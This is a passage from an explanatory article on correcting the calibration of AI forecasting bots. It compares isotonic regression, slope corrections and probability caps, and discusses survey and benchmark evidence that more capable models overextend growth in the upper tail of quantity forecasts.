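The third correction is isotonic regression, which Le used to check the Kalshi slopes. It starts from the observed frequency at each stated probability. If a higher stated probability has a lower frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two groups. For example, if 2 of 100 events given 2% had happened but only 3 of 300 given 10%, both groups would get 5/400, or 1.25%. In this data set the frequencies already rise, so the method returns them unchanged.

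| Stated | Happened, earlier forecasts | Slope alone | Slope and intercept | Isotonic | Happened, later forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 of 100 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 1 of 50 |
| 10% | 30 of 300 | 16.9% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 17 of 150 |
| 30% | 90 of 300 | 35.1% | 27.2% | 30.0% | 42 of 150 |
| 70% | 120 of 200 | 64.9% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 62 of 100 |
| 90% | 150 of 200 | 83.1% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 73 of 100 |
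| 98% | 87 of 100 | 94.4% | 91.6% | 87.0% | 44 of 50 |

The slope of 0.725 is a compromise that fits neither end well. It nearly triples the 2% forecasts, which were already accurate, and still leaves the 98% forecasts seven points too high.

The analyst now compares the corrections on the 600 later forecasts, first all together and then separately for each half of the scale.

| Correction | Log loss, all | Log loss, stated below 50% | Log loss, stated above 50% |
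|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0.420 | 0.648 |
| Slope alone | 0.499 | 0.432 | 0.592 |
| Slope and intercept | 0.487 | 0.421 | 0.579 |
| Isotonic | 0.484 | 0.420 | 0.573 |

The slope alone is an improvement by the first column, but the second column shows that it made the low forecasts worse. With the slope alone, the 350 later forecasts below 50% implied 81 events. The original probabilities implied 61, and 60 events happened.

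Isotonic regression has the best score, but its lead of 0.003 over the slope-and-intercept correction could easily be due to chance. For a stated 2%, the two methods give corrected probabilities that differ by a factor of two, and three events in 150 forecasts are too few to show which is more accurate.

Isotonic regression also has a weakness at the extremes. If 100 events are each forecast at 2%, there is a 13% chance that none of them happens even if the forecasts are exactly right. The method would then correct 2% to 0%, and the log loss would be infinite if a later event with that forecast happened. Anyone who uses it for rare events needs to set a minimum probability.

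After looking at the table, the analyst might try a slope of 1 below 50% and 0.5 above it, which matches all six of the earlier frequencies to within a percentage point. Because the analyst chose these slopes after seeing the data, they need to be tested on new questions. The correction also treats an event and its opposite inconsistently. A 30% chance that a bill will pass stays at 30%, but a 70% chance that it will fail becomes 60%, so the two no longer add up to 100%. This correction makes sense only if the questions have a consistent direction, such as always asking whether something new will happen.

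The last step is to refit the correction when the model changes. One bot maker in Metaculus's spring survey switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the season and blamed a poor result on the new model's overconfidence. A correction fitted to the first half of that season would have been based only on the old model's forecasts.

### Caps on extreme forecasts

Some developers set fixed limits on their bot's forecasts, such as 2% and 98%, instead of relying on a fitted curve at the extremes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* gathered answers from 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament. According to a later summary by Metaculus, 38% of the prize winners capped their forecasts (47% of the top 15 and 29% of the lower half). Among winners, capping correlated with the score at 0.48, more strongly than any other feature.

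This result did not recur in the next survey, Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, which covers spring 2026. There, the correlation between capping and the score was −0.03 across 41 bots. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only winners. But such surveys test many features at once, so some will correlate strongly with the score by chance, and none of the 33 features in the spring survey was significant after allowing for this. The evidence that caps helped is therefore weak.

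Suppose a bot's forecast is 0.1% and a cap on extreme forecasts changes it to 2%. The cap raises log loss by 0.019 if the event doesn't happen and lowers it by 3.0 if it does. It therefore lowers average log loss if more than about 0.64% of such events happen, or one in 157.

Metaculus multiplies the logarithm by 100 in its scores, so the cap lowers the score on each correct forecast by about 2 points and reduces the loss on a blunder by about 300. The top ten bots in the spring tournament averaged 13 to 19 points per question, so an extra 300-point loss could cancel the gains from about 20 questions. Bots do blunder by misreading units, taking old news for new, or treating an open question as already decided.

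However, a cap destroys information about rare events. Suppose a company has 9,000 risks with a true chance of 0.1% and 1,000 with a true chance of 1%, and its model estimates them all correctly. The estimates add up to 19 expected events. A cap that raises every estimate below 2% to 2% increases the total to 200, and the company can no longer tell the more dangerous risks from the rest. A slope correction would keep the two groups' estimates different.

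Allowing for a small chance that a forecast is a blunder keeps the corrected probabilities away from zero and one without creating ties. If 1% of forecasts are blunders that contain no information, and a third of all questions resolve as yes, the corrected probability is 0.99p + 0.0033. This raises 0.1% to 0.43% and 1% to 1.32%. The share of blunders has to be estimated from the bot's record, and the estimate is rough because blunders are rare.

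Whichever limit a developer uses, they must apply it after the slope correction. If the limit raises a forecast to 2% first, a slope of √3 then lowers it to 0.12%, back below the limit.

### An error that grows in one tail

The invented data set had different errors at its two ends, and a simulated game has produced a real example of this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) presents a benchmark built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, collect taxes and fight wars. A language model reads a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The researchers then continue the game to get the answers, so they don't have to wait for rare real-world shocks.

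For a quantity such as the gold in a treasury, the model gives five percentiles. It assigns a 10% chance to the treasury holding more than the 90th percentile and a 10% chance to it holding less than the 10th. The main score, CRPS, adds up the Brier penalty over every possible threshold, so it includes the tails.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared the scores of 28 models with an index of their general capability. At 30 turns, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.67. At 210 turns they forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02).

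The researchers then scored each percentile separately for the four quantities that often fall during a game. The correlation between capability and accuracy fell from 0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns for the 90th percentile, but hardly changed for the 10th. The more capable models detected fast growth and extended it further into the future, so their upper estimates were far too high when a war or a collapse ended the growth.

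The more capable models' upper estimates were nevertheless closer to calibrated on average. At 210 turns, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. They scored worse because their misses were larger. The penalty for a 90th percentile is 0.9 times the shortfall if it is below the outcome and 0.1 times the excess if it is above. If a treasury ends with 500 gold, the penalty is 90 for an estimate of 400 and 1,950 for an estimate of 20,000. Enormous estimates in a few games can therefore make the score much worse even as they bring coverage closer to 90%.

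One symmetric parameter cannot correct this. "The treasury will exceed the 90th percentile" and "the treasury will fall below the 10th" are both 10% forecasts, so a slope correction must give them the same new probability. The treasury exceeded the 90th percentile about 39% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues also mention an analysis in which about half of the treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the longest horizons. The share of outcomes below the 10th percentile had almost no correlation with capability (0.01), while the upper tail shifted from weaker models to stronger ones. A correction fitted to an older model might therefore still suit a newer model's lower tail but be wrong for its upper tail.

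The problem did not show up in a Brier score at a single threshold. Merrill and colleagues used the same percentile forecasts to calculate the probability that each quantity would exceed its median outcome, then scored those probabilities. More capable models did better on this score, with a correlation of 0.50, but worse on the CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51.

The pattern also appeared in weekly measles cases from 1928 to 1962, where the correlation was 0.64 two weeks ahead and about −0.4 16 weeks ahead. It did not appear in influenza data or in artificial series that grew linearly before a crash, so it seems to require accelerating growth that may suddenly end. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation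 but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

These are forecasts of quantities, and the most capable model tested was Opus 4.6, so newer models may behave differently. Other evidence on forecasts of quantities doesn't establish whether one-sided errors are common. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that time-series forecasting models that were overconfident overall were more overconfident at the 10th and 90th percentiles, but its measure combines the two ends. An analyst has to score each end separately to find out whether one slope is enough.
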